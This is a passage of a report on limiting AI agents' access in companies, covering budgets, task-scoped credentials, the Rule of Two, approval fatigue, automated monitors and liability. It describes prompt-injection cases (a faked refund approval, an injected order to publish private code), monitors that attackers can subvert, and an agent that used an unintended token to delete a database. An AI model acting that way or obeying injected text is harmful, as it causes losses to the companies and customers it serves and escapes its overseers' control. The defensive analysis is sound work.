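*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for the harm an agent could do with it, and gives each agent a fixed ceiling that its actions gradually use up. An agent that hands work to another can't pass on more access or a higher ceiling than it has itself. The paper proves that a chain of such handovers can never enlarge the set of resources within reach. It doesn't prove that the harm scores are right, and a database with too low a score would remain exposed.

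Mohammadi proposes a similar limit in money, shared by all of a company's agents. Before an agent acts, the system deducts from this limit a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery. In the procurement simulation, the estimate was 52% of the purchase price. With correct estimates, none of the 300 runs exceeded the company's tolerance. When the system deducted only half the correct amount, 32% of runs did. When it deducted four times the correct amount, the agents could complete only 5% of their proposed purchases, by value.

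Underestimating what an action could cost is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate may go unnoticed until the company loses money, while staff complain right away when an overestimate blocks a purchase. A company that is unsure what an action could cost should therefore start with a high estimate and lower it as evidence comes in. I would use a fixed limit to set an agent's access, expected loss to judge whether a control is worth its price, and scores only to decide which agents to assess first.

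### Whether worst-case reasoning would forbid every agent

Under this procedure, a company assesses only what an agent could complete with enforced controls in place. If it considered every imaginable disaster and ignored the controls, it would never deploy an agent, because almost any useful one could do something terrible. In the worked example, a company that would refuse to risk $40,000 in 20 minutes might readily accept a risk of $68.

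Limits also don't have to stop much ordinary work. In Mohammadi's simulation, a shared budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all routine purchases before the price alert, and half that budget still let through 93% of them. The limits mainly blocked the sudden burst of buying, of which the full budget allowed only 14%. Some of the blocked purchases might have been good ones. Once the burst had used up the budget, routine purchases also had to wait until the budget was renewed.

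The tightest cap on the support agent isn't necessarily the best, because it could block legitimate edits. The agent's 480,000 tasks a year average about 55 an hour around the clock. If half of them need an edit, that is about 27 edits an hour, but busy hours could easily exceed the cap of 50. A cap of 200 an hour would leave much more room. It would raise the expected yearly loss by $960, to about $1,286, which is still over 99% less than with no cap.

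Narrowing an agent's permissions can keep it from completing tasks on its own. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a small model that reads a task description and decides which permissions an agent should get. The model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of 100 invented office tasks, which would then fail or need a person's help.

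Suppose the support agent saves the company $2 on each task, another invented figure, for a total of $960,000 a year. If narrower permissions sent 21% of the tasks back to staff, the company would lose $201,600 of those savings. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the expected loss without any controls is $192,000, so narrowing the permissions would cost slightly more than it could save. It could easily pay for itself at the highest failure rate consistent with 1,000 clean tests. The company should try the cap on edits first, because it would prevent most of the loss at a much lower cost.

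A fair comparison also includes the harm that would happen without the agent. Srivastava recommends measuring the additional loss against a stated alternative, and notes that this figure can be negative. If employees now enter wrong addresses more often than the agent would, the agent may reduce total losses even though it would lose more on its worst day than they would on theirs.

The objection is strongest when the agent can't do its job without the dangerous permission. An agent that repairs live systems overnight has to be able to change them, and a cap low enough to prevent serious damage might also prevent the repair. The company can still delay deletions and keep backups out of the agent's reach, but it can't bring the worst loss close to zero. It has to compare the remaining loss with the cost of an outage that lasts until an engineer wakes up.

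## Narrowing an agent's access, and what that costs

A company can restrict an agent through its instructions, its training, the tools it is given, the credentials behind those tools, the systems it acts on and the approvals it needs. Instructions and training change what the model tries to do. The other controls limit what it can do, and they sometimes block work that people want done.

### Why a limit outside the model holds

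Suppose a support agent may refund up to $100, and a customer's message claims that a manager has approved $900. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the model may follow the customer's message instead. If the payment system enforces the limit, it rejects the $900 refund. It receives only an order number and an amount, not the customer's message, so better wording would not help the attacker.

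Surapani and colleagues connect this to complete mediation, an old security principle that requires a check on every attempted access when it happens, rather than checking a credential once and allowing whatever follows. Microsoft, which sells identity and security products, advises every service that an agent calls to recheck the agent's permissions on each call. A service that relies on an earlier check can be the weak point in the whole chain.

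An enforced limit works only if it covers every way the agent could take the action and the agent can't change it. At PocketOS, the agent found a token that nobody had meant to give it, so a limit on its official credential would not have protected the database. The limit also has to express the right rule, since a $100 limit on payments doesn't stop an agent from sending $90 to the wrong person.

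### Instructions

An instruction is the easiest control to add. On ToolPrivBench, the test in which agents choose between weak and powerful tools, Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions. They also told agents to respond to a failure by retrying the tool or trying another at the same level before using a more powerful one. These instructions reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools, but they worked less well once the weaker tools had begun to fail.

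Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October. With a similar instruction, the share of scenarios in which Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool before trying all three weak ones fell from 18.0% to 3.9%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it fell from 63.4% to 21.3%.

The instruction is worth including because it has almost no downside and often helps agents finish their tasks. But no company can tell in advance which cases it will fail to cover. In OpenAI's workplace tests, a policy on when to stop and ask reduced unauthorised transactions but did not reduce Astra's data leaks.

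### Training

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably teach a model to avoid tools more powerful than it needs. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's unnecessary use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The tasks in ToolPrivBench are all legitimate, so learning when to refuse a request does little to help a model choose which tool to use.

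Yang and colleagues then trained three small models to prefer weaker tools. They first trained the models on 1,994 example runs that showed patient use of weak tools, then had them practise on 1,199 other tasks. A model earned one point for finishing a task with weak tools alone and lost one point for using a powerful tool before trying all the weak ones.

After training, the rate of unnecessary use of powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.02% for Qwen3-8B. The rate after training was 39.71% for Qwen3-4B and 18.93% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting. The models kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use, so the training did little damage to their other abilities.

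These results may overstate the benefit in real work. In both training and testing, a weak tool failed on its first call and worked on its second, so the models could learn that a retry always works. A real service may stay down for hours. Most companies also rent their models and can't retrain them this way, so they depend on the developer to do it.

### The tools the model sees

A company can remove a powerful tool from the agent's list. In ToolPrivBench, this would have eliminated unnecessary use of powerful tools without making any task impossible, because the weaker tools were always sufficient. In practice, some tasks need the powerful tool, and the agent may still be able to find the tool's credential after the tool is removed.

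Parkinson and colleagues tested a milder change, labeling each tool with its privilege. The label, which the agent was free to ignore, gave a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. For example, a tool that changed an employee's manager through the normal personnel system might be marked "write, cost 3/10", and one that wrote directly to the database "administer, cost 8/10".

The results for Qwen3.5-397B show the general pattern:

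| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither labels nor instruction | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels halved early use of powerful tools but hardly changed how often the agent eventually used one. In one scenario about publishing an article, the agent without labels tried one weak tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three weak tools before using the same powerful one. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

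The labels worked because they contained information about privilege. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant response times in the same format, early use did not fall significantly on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. On two small models, the labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their values were random, so they don't have to be perfect. However, an agent may also follow a false label that an attacker has planted.

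The instruction alone sometimes worked better than the instruction combined with labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 30.0% of scenarios without using a powerful tool when it had only the instruction, and 20.0% when it had both. It often stopped after three errors and reported the failure, which the test counts as unfinished, though a company might prefer it. Labels cut Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because the model began calling tools that didn't exist.

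The experiment ran each condition only once, and its labels separated weak tools from powerful ones perfectly, which a company's own labels probably won't do. But even with the best combination, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios where it never needed one. A company that can't accept that rate has to remove the agent's permission to use those tools.

### Credentials for a single task

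With task-scoped access, a company grants an agent access for one task and withdraws it when the task ends. Someone has to decide what access each task needs, and no administrator can do that thousands of times a day. In September 2026, Noyan, an independent researcher, tested whether a small language model could make the decision instead.

The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of an invented company. There were 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan gave three points to each of the four riskiest permissions, two to each of eight others and one to each of the remaining three, so an agent with every permission held 31 points. The model was trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. It used each task's description to estimate which permissions the task required, with a higher threshold for riskier ones.

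Limiting permissions by department removed an average of 8.65 of the 31 points (27.9%), and adding the model raised this to 26.15 points (84.4%). Few companies give every agent every permission, so a fairer comparison starts from the department limits. The model removed 78.3% of the points those limits left.

The 84.4% counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The model alone withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and the combined system did so in 23%. The department limits added only 0.2 percentage points to the 84.4%, by removing permissions that two tasks needed.

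Before running the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over the 15 types. No setting met both conditions. The 21% of tasks in which a necessary permission was withheld comes from a test of only 100 tasks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, but even 14% is above the limit.

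A model that grants permissions more freely blocks fewer tasks but leaves agents with more access than they need. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model given six examples and no special training, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings.

Noyan suggests that finer permissions would help more than a better model. The permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the remaining excess, weighted by risk, because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. A fixed list of approved outside email recipients also reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 18%.

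Noyan's system also had three rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. These rules removed no additional permissions while the model was working. Without the model, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan proposes blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use it after the first, but has not tested this.

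The system relies on the task description being honest. If an attacker can write or alter it, the model will grant whatever access the false description seems to need. The test included only legitimate tasks, 600 in all, so it did not measure this risk. The design does protect against malicious text that the agent reads later, because the permissions are already fixed by then.

Noyan wrote the study alone, and nobody has tested the system on a real company's tasks. A language model produced the labels for the correct permissions, though an independent expert's labels agreed with them closely. The study is good evidence that a small model can often infer permissions from an honest description. It is much weaker evidence that a company would see the same 84.4%, or could let the system block work without a quick way to appeal.

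### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following in one session: untrusted text, private data and an outward channel. The second category also includes access to sensitive systems, and the third includes the power to change something, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes a record or pays an invoice. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports that an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval.

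The rule is easy to apply but restrictive in practice. An ordinary support agent reads strangers' messages, looks up private records and sends replies, so it has all three properties even if it can't issue refunds. So does a procurement agent that reads quotes, checks vendor records and raises orders. A company can split the work between agents, but must then control what they pass to each other.

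The rule also addresses only prompt injection. No attacker was steering the PocketOS agent, and it could have followed the rule and still deleted the database. A company therefore needs to limit destructive actions even by agents that follow the rule.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues, the team behind the GitHub token example, propose letting an agent's access stretch during a task and shrink again afterwards. They call this elastic least privilege, and it has five parts:

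- The baseline is the small amount of access the agent always has, such as reading public bug reports.
- The envelope is the most its owner will let it request, such as writing to any of 50 repositories.
- The ceiling forbids certain actions and combinations whatever the agent's budget, such as deleting a repository or breaking the Rule of Two.
- A lease gives the agent an extra permission for a limited time. In the example, it can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20.
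- The budget pays for extra permissions by the minute and refills slowly. If it runs out, the agent loses everything above its baseline.

The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where each w is the power of one extra permission. Reading costs 1, writing 3 and administering 9. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for a permission requested soon after other requests, which makes a burst of requests expensive. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. Under the Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when one of the three properties is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

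Suppose an agent has read public bug reports and now has to fix a build in a public repository. Read access to the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds an outward channel, so read and write access together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that requested both at once and held them for 20 minutes would use 240 units.

A more careful agent could read for six minutes, which costs 9 units, and request write access only when it knew what to change. The second request raises the rate slightly, to about 14 units a minute. Six minutes of write access at that rate cost 84 units, so the whole task costs 93. The agent also holds write access for six minutes instead of 20, which leaves less time for an attacker to misuse it through an injected instruction.

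In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code and try to publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. It can't publish the code, because the ceiling blocks it from opening a public pull request after it has read private data. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can hold and for how long. The owner receives one combined request covering 22 more repositories, which is easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

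Nobody has tested elastic least privilege in practice. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and produced the two examples with a short simulation. The experiment with privilege labels gives some reason to think that agents respond to visible costs. But those agents had no budget to spend, and for most models the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools.

The proposal has practical problems too. An attacker could block legitimate work by making an agent waste its budget. The ceiling would also stop a developer's agent from moving private code into a public repository after reading public bug reports. Even if the developer wanted this, the owner would have to approve an exception. And the system can count only the access it issues, so neither the ceiling nor the budget would apply to a token left in a file. The proposal's simplest part, permissions that expire,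 is already available in many products, and a company can use it without adopting the prices.

### How people approve requests

The 93% approval rate for permission requests that Parkinson and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post of 25 March 2026 about the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic writes that these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

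Users had two ways to avoid the prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous actions, but they had to configure it for each new capability. Or they could turn off all permission checks, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. A tiresome control can therefore lead people to choose a less safe option.

Anthropic replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code with auto mode, in which Claude makes the permission decisions itself and separate safeguards check actions before they run (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). In August 2026, Anthropic extended auto mode to most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). By then, users were approving 97% of prompts.

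A test with dangerous commands is more informative than an approval rate. According to the vendor Hyrax, which summarised Anthropic's data, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic, which sells the product and ran the test, concludes that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. It also reports that business customers using auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, though keen users may have been more likely to turn it on. The summary doesn't include how many safe commands the check blocked, so it is unclear how much the check disrupts legitimate work.

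The automated check still missed 116 dangerous commands (11%). It relies on a language model, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that attackers can subvert models that monitor other models. The check is a good replacement for a tired person clicking "approve" on routine commands, but not for a payment limit or a read-only credential.

People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Users probably rejected some of those plans because they preferred a different approach, so the figures don't show that they would catch a dangerous plan 39% of the time. Still, a company will probably get more careful decisions by asking people to approve a whole task once than by asking them to approve 50 separate steps.

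An injected instruction can shape how an agent explains a request to the reviewer, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts that the credential system holds, such as the task and the exact permissions requested. Approval works best for rare, serious actions, with a reviewer who has time to refuse.

### Comparing the controls

No study has tested all these controls on the same tasks, so readers can't rank them by the percentages in this table. The percentages show what each control achieved in its own test and where its drawbacks are.

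| Control | Harm prevented | Tasks wrongly blocked | Delay | Burden on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Early use of powerful tools fell from 38.4% to 9.9% for Qwen3.5-397B; no guarantee | Few; completion fell from 96.0% to 93.0% | Some extra retries | Very low |
| Training | Unnecessary use fell from 64.9% to 27.02% for Qwen3-8B; no guarantee | Probably few; other abilities barely changed | Little once trained | Falls on the model's developer |
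| Shorter tool list | Prevents use of the missing tool, unless the agent finds another route | Every task that needs the tool | None until a task needs it | Someone maintains the list |
| Task-scoped credentials | Removed 84.4% of weighted permissions in Noyan's test, including some that tasks needed | 23% in the same test | Short for the decision, longer when a permission is missing | Staff handle missing permissions |
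| Limit at the affected system | Caps the loss whatever the model does | Legitimate actions above the limit | None below the limit | Someone sets and reviews the limit |
| Human approval | Testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands | Few, if people approve nearly everything | Every request waits for a person | High |

A company should generally start with the limit at the affected system, because it prevents the largest losses and interferes only with unusual actions, as the cap on edits did in the worked example. Short-lived credentials are a sensible next step, since they also protect against uses of the access that nobody thought to limit. Instructions and labels can then help the agent run into these limits less often, which saves time even where they add little security.

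The order changes for harm that such a limit can't catch. For example, calling the supplier guards against a fraudulent change of bank details, and narrower read access guards against a single request that returns the whole database.

Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. The same can happen to exceptions made when a control blocks urgent work. Each exception should therefore expire automatically, and the company can track how often people request one to help judge whether the control is too tight.

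### Which controls suit each deployment

Task-scoped credentials suit coding agents best. A developer usually writes the task, so the task description is more trustworthy than a customer's message, and the developer is available to grant a missing permission. Even if a fifth of tasks needed another permission, each delay might be only a minute or two. The agent could start with read access to one repository and gain write access to its own branch when it is ready to make changes.

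An automated check can reasonably screen a coding agent's routine commands if the agent runs on a machine without production credentials. A person can then concentrate on the few actions that version control can't undo.

A support agent needs a different source for its permissions, because a stranger writes the request. If a model like Noyan's read the customer's message and chose the permissions, an attacker could ask for more access by describing a bigger problem. The company should instead tie the credential to the open case and the customer's verified identity.

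Having staff approve every reply would be expensive. The support agent in the worked example handles 480,000 tasks a year, so spending one minute reviewing each would take 8,000 hours, the work of at least four full-time employees. Automated checks in the CRM and the payment system can handle ordinary cases and leave the exceptions to staff.

Procurement agents handle fewer, larger transactions, so human approval is much more practical. A finance team that approves 20 new commitments a day can examine each one, and a supplier can usually wait a few hours for an answer. The purchasing steps are also known in advance, so fixed roles may work nearly as well as permissions chosen for each task.

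Routine invoices from existing suppliers can go through without approval if they pass the three-way match and stay below a daily total. Holding the rest for a person to approve will delay some honest suppliers' payments by a day, but that usually does less harm than sending the money to a thief.

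## Deciding whether to deploy, and who answers for the loss

Once a company deploying an agent has narrowed its access as far as the work allows, it has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The company usually bears most of the loss when the agent goes wrong, so someone with the authority to accept a loss of that size should make and sign the decision before launch.

### A gate with three outcomes

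The decision works best when the company requires it for every agent before granting access to live systems. The options are to deploy the agent, deploy it with narrower access, or not deploy it.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | A full list of the agent's access; a worst loss the company can afford with its enforced controls; tests showing that those controls hold; a drill in which staff stopped the agent and revoked its credentials | The manager whose business uses the agent, and the security chief for the controls |
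| Deploy with narrower access | An estimate showing that the loss is too large as proposed but affordable under specific limits; proof before launch that the limits work | The same two people, who also set a date to review the limits |
| Do not deploy | Any one of these: nobody will own the agent, nobody can list its access, the company can neither afford nor limit the worst loss, or simpler software would do the job | Either person can refuse, and only an executive with authority over the possible loss can overrule them |

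This division of signatures follows advice that Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio gave to Zorz. He says the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, and the security chief should own the limits on access and the means of stopping the agent. Security teams end up owning business decisions when a company names nobody else. This works poorly because a security chief takes the blame for incidents but gets little credit for savings, and so has reason to refuse too often. For a procurement agent, the finance chief should sign as well.

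The evidence has to be specific. In the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz reported, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A company that relied on evidence of general visibility could approve an agent whose actions it can't reconstruct.

A coding agent that proposes changes from a machine without production credentials should pass easily. A support agent that can replace a customer's email address without confirmation should wait until the CRM enforces a check. A company should refuse a procurement agent that can create a vendor and pay it, but might approve the same agent if it only prepared the payment.

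### OpenAI's checklist

OpenAI ends its guide with a checklist to help chief information security officers decide which agents are ready for production or wider use. It has seven items:

- Keep an inventory of pilot and production agents, with each one's owner, purpose, reach and possible actions.
- Rank agents by what they could affect, which actions they could complete without another decision, and how hard those would be to reverse.
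- Before extending an agent's reach, write down how it could fail, what could influence it and which actions need approval.
- Limit access to the task and its duration, with an independent check before the agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.
- Test the safeguards with malicious instructions and inappropriate tool calls.
- Review the agent again when its tools, data access, autonomy or execution environment change.
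- Make sure that security staff can see who authorised an action, what the agent did and what changed, and can stop it.

OpenAI sells agents, and the checklist reflects that. It covers how to prepare an agent for deployment but gives no level of loss at which a company should decide against deploying one. The individual items are still sound. Several would reduce what customers can do with OpenAI's products, and government agencies with nothing to sell recommend similar measures.

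OpenAI's list of changes that call for a new review doesn't include a change of model. A company should add that to its own list, because a new model can behave differently with the same permissions. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The company should repeat the tests of the agent's behaviour, though it needn't repeat the whole assessment. It also needs a supplier who will announce model changes in advance.

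Other changes can be harder to notice. OpenAI warns that an update can add a write action to a read-only connector, and recommends blocking the action until its owner has reviewed it. Access to new data requires a new estimate of what the agent could disclose. Removing an approval step also reopens the decision to deploy, even if permissions stay the same, because the agent can then complete actions that a person used to have to approve.

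### The Five Eyes guidance

The guidance that CISA and its partners released on 1 May 2026 is more cautious than OpenAI's checklist. It is advice rather than law. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way people set the system up. In the agencies' example, a support agent keeps relying on a permission check from start-up, and an attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses it to reach billing and refunds.
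- Behaviour risks include an agent reaching its goal in a harmful way, such as turning off security updates to keep a server running without interruption.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent may invent a result, for example, and others may treat it as true.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can work out from the scattered logs which of them caused it.

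The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out any procurement agent that can commit much money. It would also rule out almost every support agent, because customer records are sensitive.

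The rest of the document is less absolute. The agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, and agents limited to low-risk tasks would rarely need either. They also advise organisations to increase access and autonomy in stages and to reduce them after failures. The most sensible reading is that an agent should start with low-risk work and take on more only when evidence supports it. A company that starts with customer records or payments departs from the advice and should write down why.

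Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A procurement team could apply this by holding the agent's payments until the next morning, so that staff can cancel a mistaken payment before the money leaves the bank.

The agencies also suggest reducing or eliminating a low-value process instead of automating it. If nobody reads a weekly supplier report, the company can stop producing it rather than give an agent access to the data. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that not every task needs a language model.

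On 24 July, the Australian agency repeated its advice, urging organisations to review the guidance and to balance innovation with security (ASD, 2026). GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the agency issued another reminder in August, prompted by the gym-booking incident.

### Whether existing security practice is enough

Some security professionals doubt that agents need special treatment. Cosgrove (2026), marketing chief of the security vendor Mimecast, argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. She concedes that companies can't simply apply their existing tools to agents. Kirby (2026), security chief at the identity software vendor Ping Identity, takes the opposite view in *When identity isn't human*. He considers traditional identity controls too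 static for agents.

The principles seem to carry over to agents. A narrower token would have protected PocketOS's database, and segregation of duties is much older than computers. The Five Eyes agencies likewise tell organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but add that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. An annual review of permissions may suit an employee whose job rarely changes, but it does little to control an agent that gets a different task every few minutes.

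In Help Net Security's *The AI safety conversation is focused on the wrong layer* (2026), Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of Teleport, says that companies already have short-lived credentials and enforceable policies, and that the problem is that every platform implements them differently. This is plausible, though Teleport sells a product marketed as unifying them. A company can easily test the claim by trying to revoke one agent's access everywhere and counting the systems it has to change.

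### What delay costs

Businesses that fear delay have a reasonable case, because each month spent debating deployment delays productivity gains. According to PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance*, executives report measurable gains, especially in back-office work, while their risk and compliance colleagues want clearer frameworks before they allow more autonomy.

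The hypothetical support agent in the worked example would save $960,000 a year, so each month of delay costs $80,000. Its worst weekend would cost $800,000 without a cap on edits and $12,000 with one. Waiting a month for engineers to build the cap is easy to justify if an $800,000 loss is at all likely. Waiting another six months for a committee to study the remaining $12,000 risk would cost $480,000, which isn't worthwhile unless the committee is examining a different risk, such as disclosure of the records.

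The review before deployment should take less time when the worst harm an agent could cause is small. An agent that reads public documentation may need only an owner and an entry in the inventory. Reviewers can then focus on agents that touch customer data, production systems or money.

### NIST's work on agent standards

A company can't yet rely on a finished standard to make this decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began a programme on agents in early 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says the programme consists of industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told financial institutions that early comments might shape the standards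 before those standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

In a post of 27 August, NIST warned against lending an agent a person's credentials and against relying too heavily on approval prompts, according to a Japanese news report, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. The post described an alternative in which people approve a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves the plan. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the kind of credential that attackers stole from Salesloft.

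*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. It should also have minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with working examples, so for now a company can use the principles to question suppliers but can't ask for a certificate of compliance.

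NIST also worked with the National Security Agency and CISA on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, which they published on 16 October. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but companies that deploy agents can use them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a deployment starts and again before it resumes after an incident, much like the gate described above.

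The practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. SI stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order told US agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". An unauthorised payment can count as a control incident if the agent decided to make it on its own. If a prompt injection caused the payment, the payment is instructed under this definition, so the injection would not count as a control incident in its own right.

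The National Law Review article, written by staff at a law firm, predicts that the definition will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. If it does, the cause of a wrong payment could determine who has to cover it. That cause is often hard to establish, so companies have a financial reason to keep transcripts as well as logs.

### Deployers, suppliers and the courts

OpenAI writes that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. A deployer that runs the agent on its own systems manages the credentials and access controls, and the supplier provides the model. When the supplier runs the agent, the supplier also has to secure the service, isolate customers from one another and protect any credentials it stores. The deployer still chooses what data the agent can see and what it may do without approval.

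The supplier and the deployer can both contribute to a loss, as in the Drift theft, and their contract then affects how much the deployer can recover. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If a company pays $60,000 a year for a support agent under such a contract and the agent does $800,000 of damage, the company might recover only $60,000, even if the supplier was at fault. It might recover nothing if the agent merely used permissions that the company had granted. The National Law Review article advises companies to check their contracts' terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses).

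The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, although another page on its website said otherwise. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misinformed him, and ordered it to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees.

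*Moffatt* was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information, not an agent that changed a record or paid somebody. But its reasoning would apply naturally to a support agent that promises a refund, because a customer can't tell which of a company's statements came from software the company doesn't stand behind.

An earlier case suggests that a company may also struggle to get out of a bad purchase. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that the exchange Quoine broke its contract by cancelling automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the program followed fixed rules. It is much less clear whose knowledge would count for an agent that chooses its own steps.

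Nandakumara is broadly right that regulators and courts have been consistent on accountability, but goes too far in saying that "the vendor is never the answer". In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a supplier of screening software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The ruling only let the claim proceed, but a supplier whose software makes decisions for its customers can't assume that those customers will be the only defendants.

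### Duties a company can't pass to an agent

Giving a support agent access to personal data brings further legal duties. The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation require companies to protect personal data with measures suited to the risk and to use no more of it than they need. A company would struggle to justify giving an agent access to every customer's record when each case involves one customer.

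Good logs also help a company assess a data breach. A UK company generally has 72 hours after learning of a serious breach to notify the regulator. If its logs don't show which records the agent read, it may have to assume that strangers saw all of them. But keeping every transcript creates another store of personal data, so OpenAI recommends preserving the evidence of each decision while minimising the private content.

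For procurement agents, the main duties concern financial controls. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's management must assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its reports. An agent account that can both create vendors and release payments is the kind of weakness auditors look for. The executives remain answerable for it even if the agent has never made a wrong payment.

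Financial firms in the UK and Australia also have to name the senior managers responsible for defined areas. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators can take action against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has imposed similar duties on executives at banks since March 2024 and at insurers and pension funds since March 2025.

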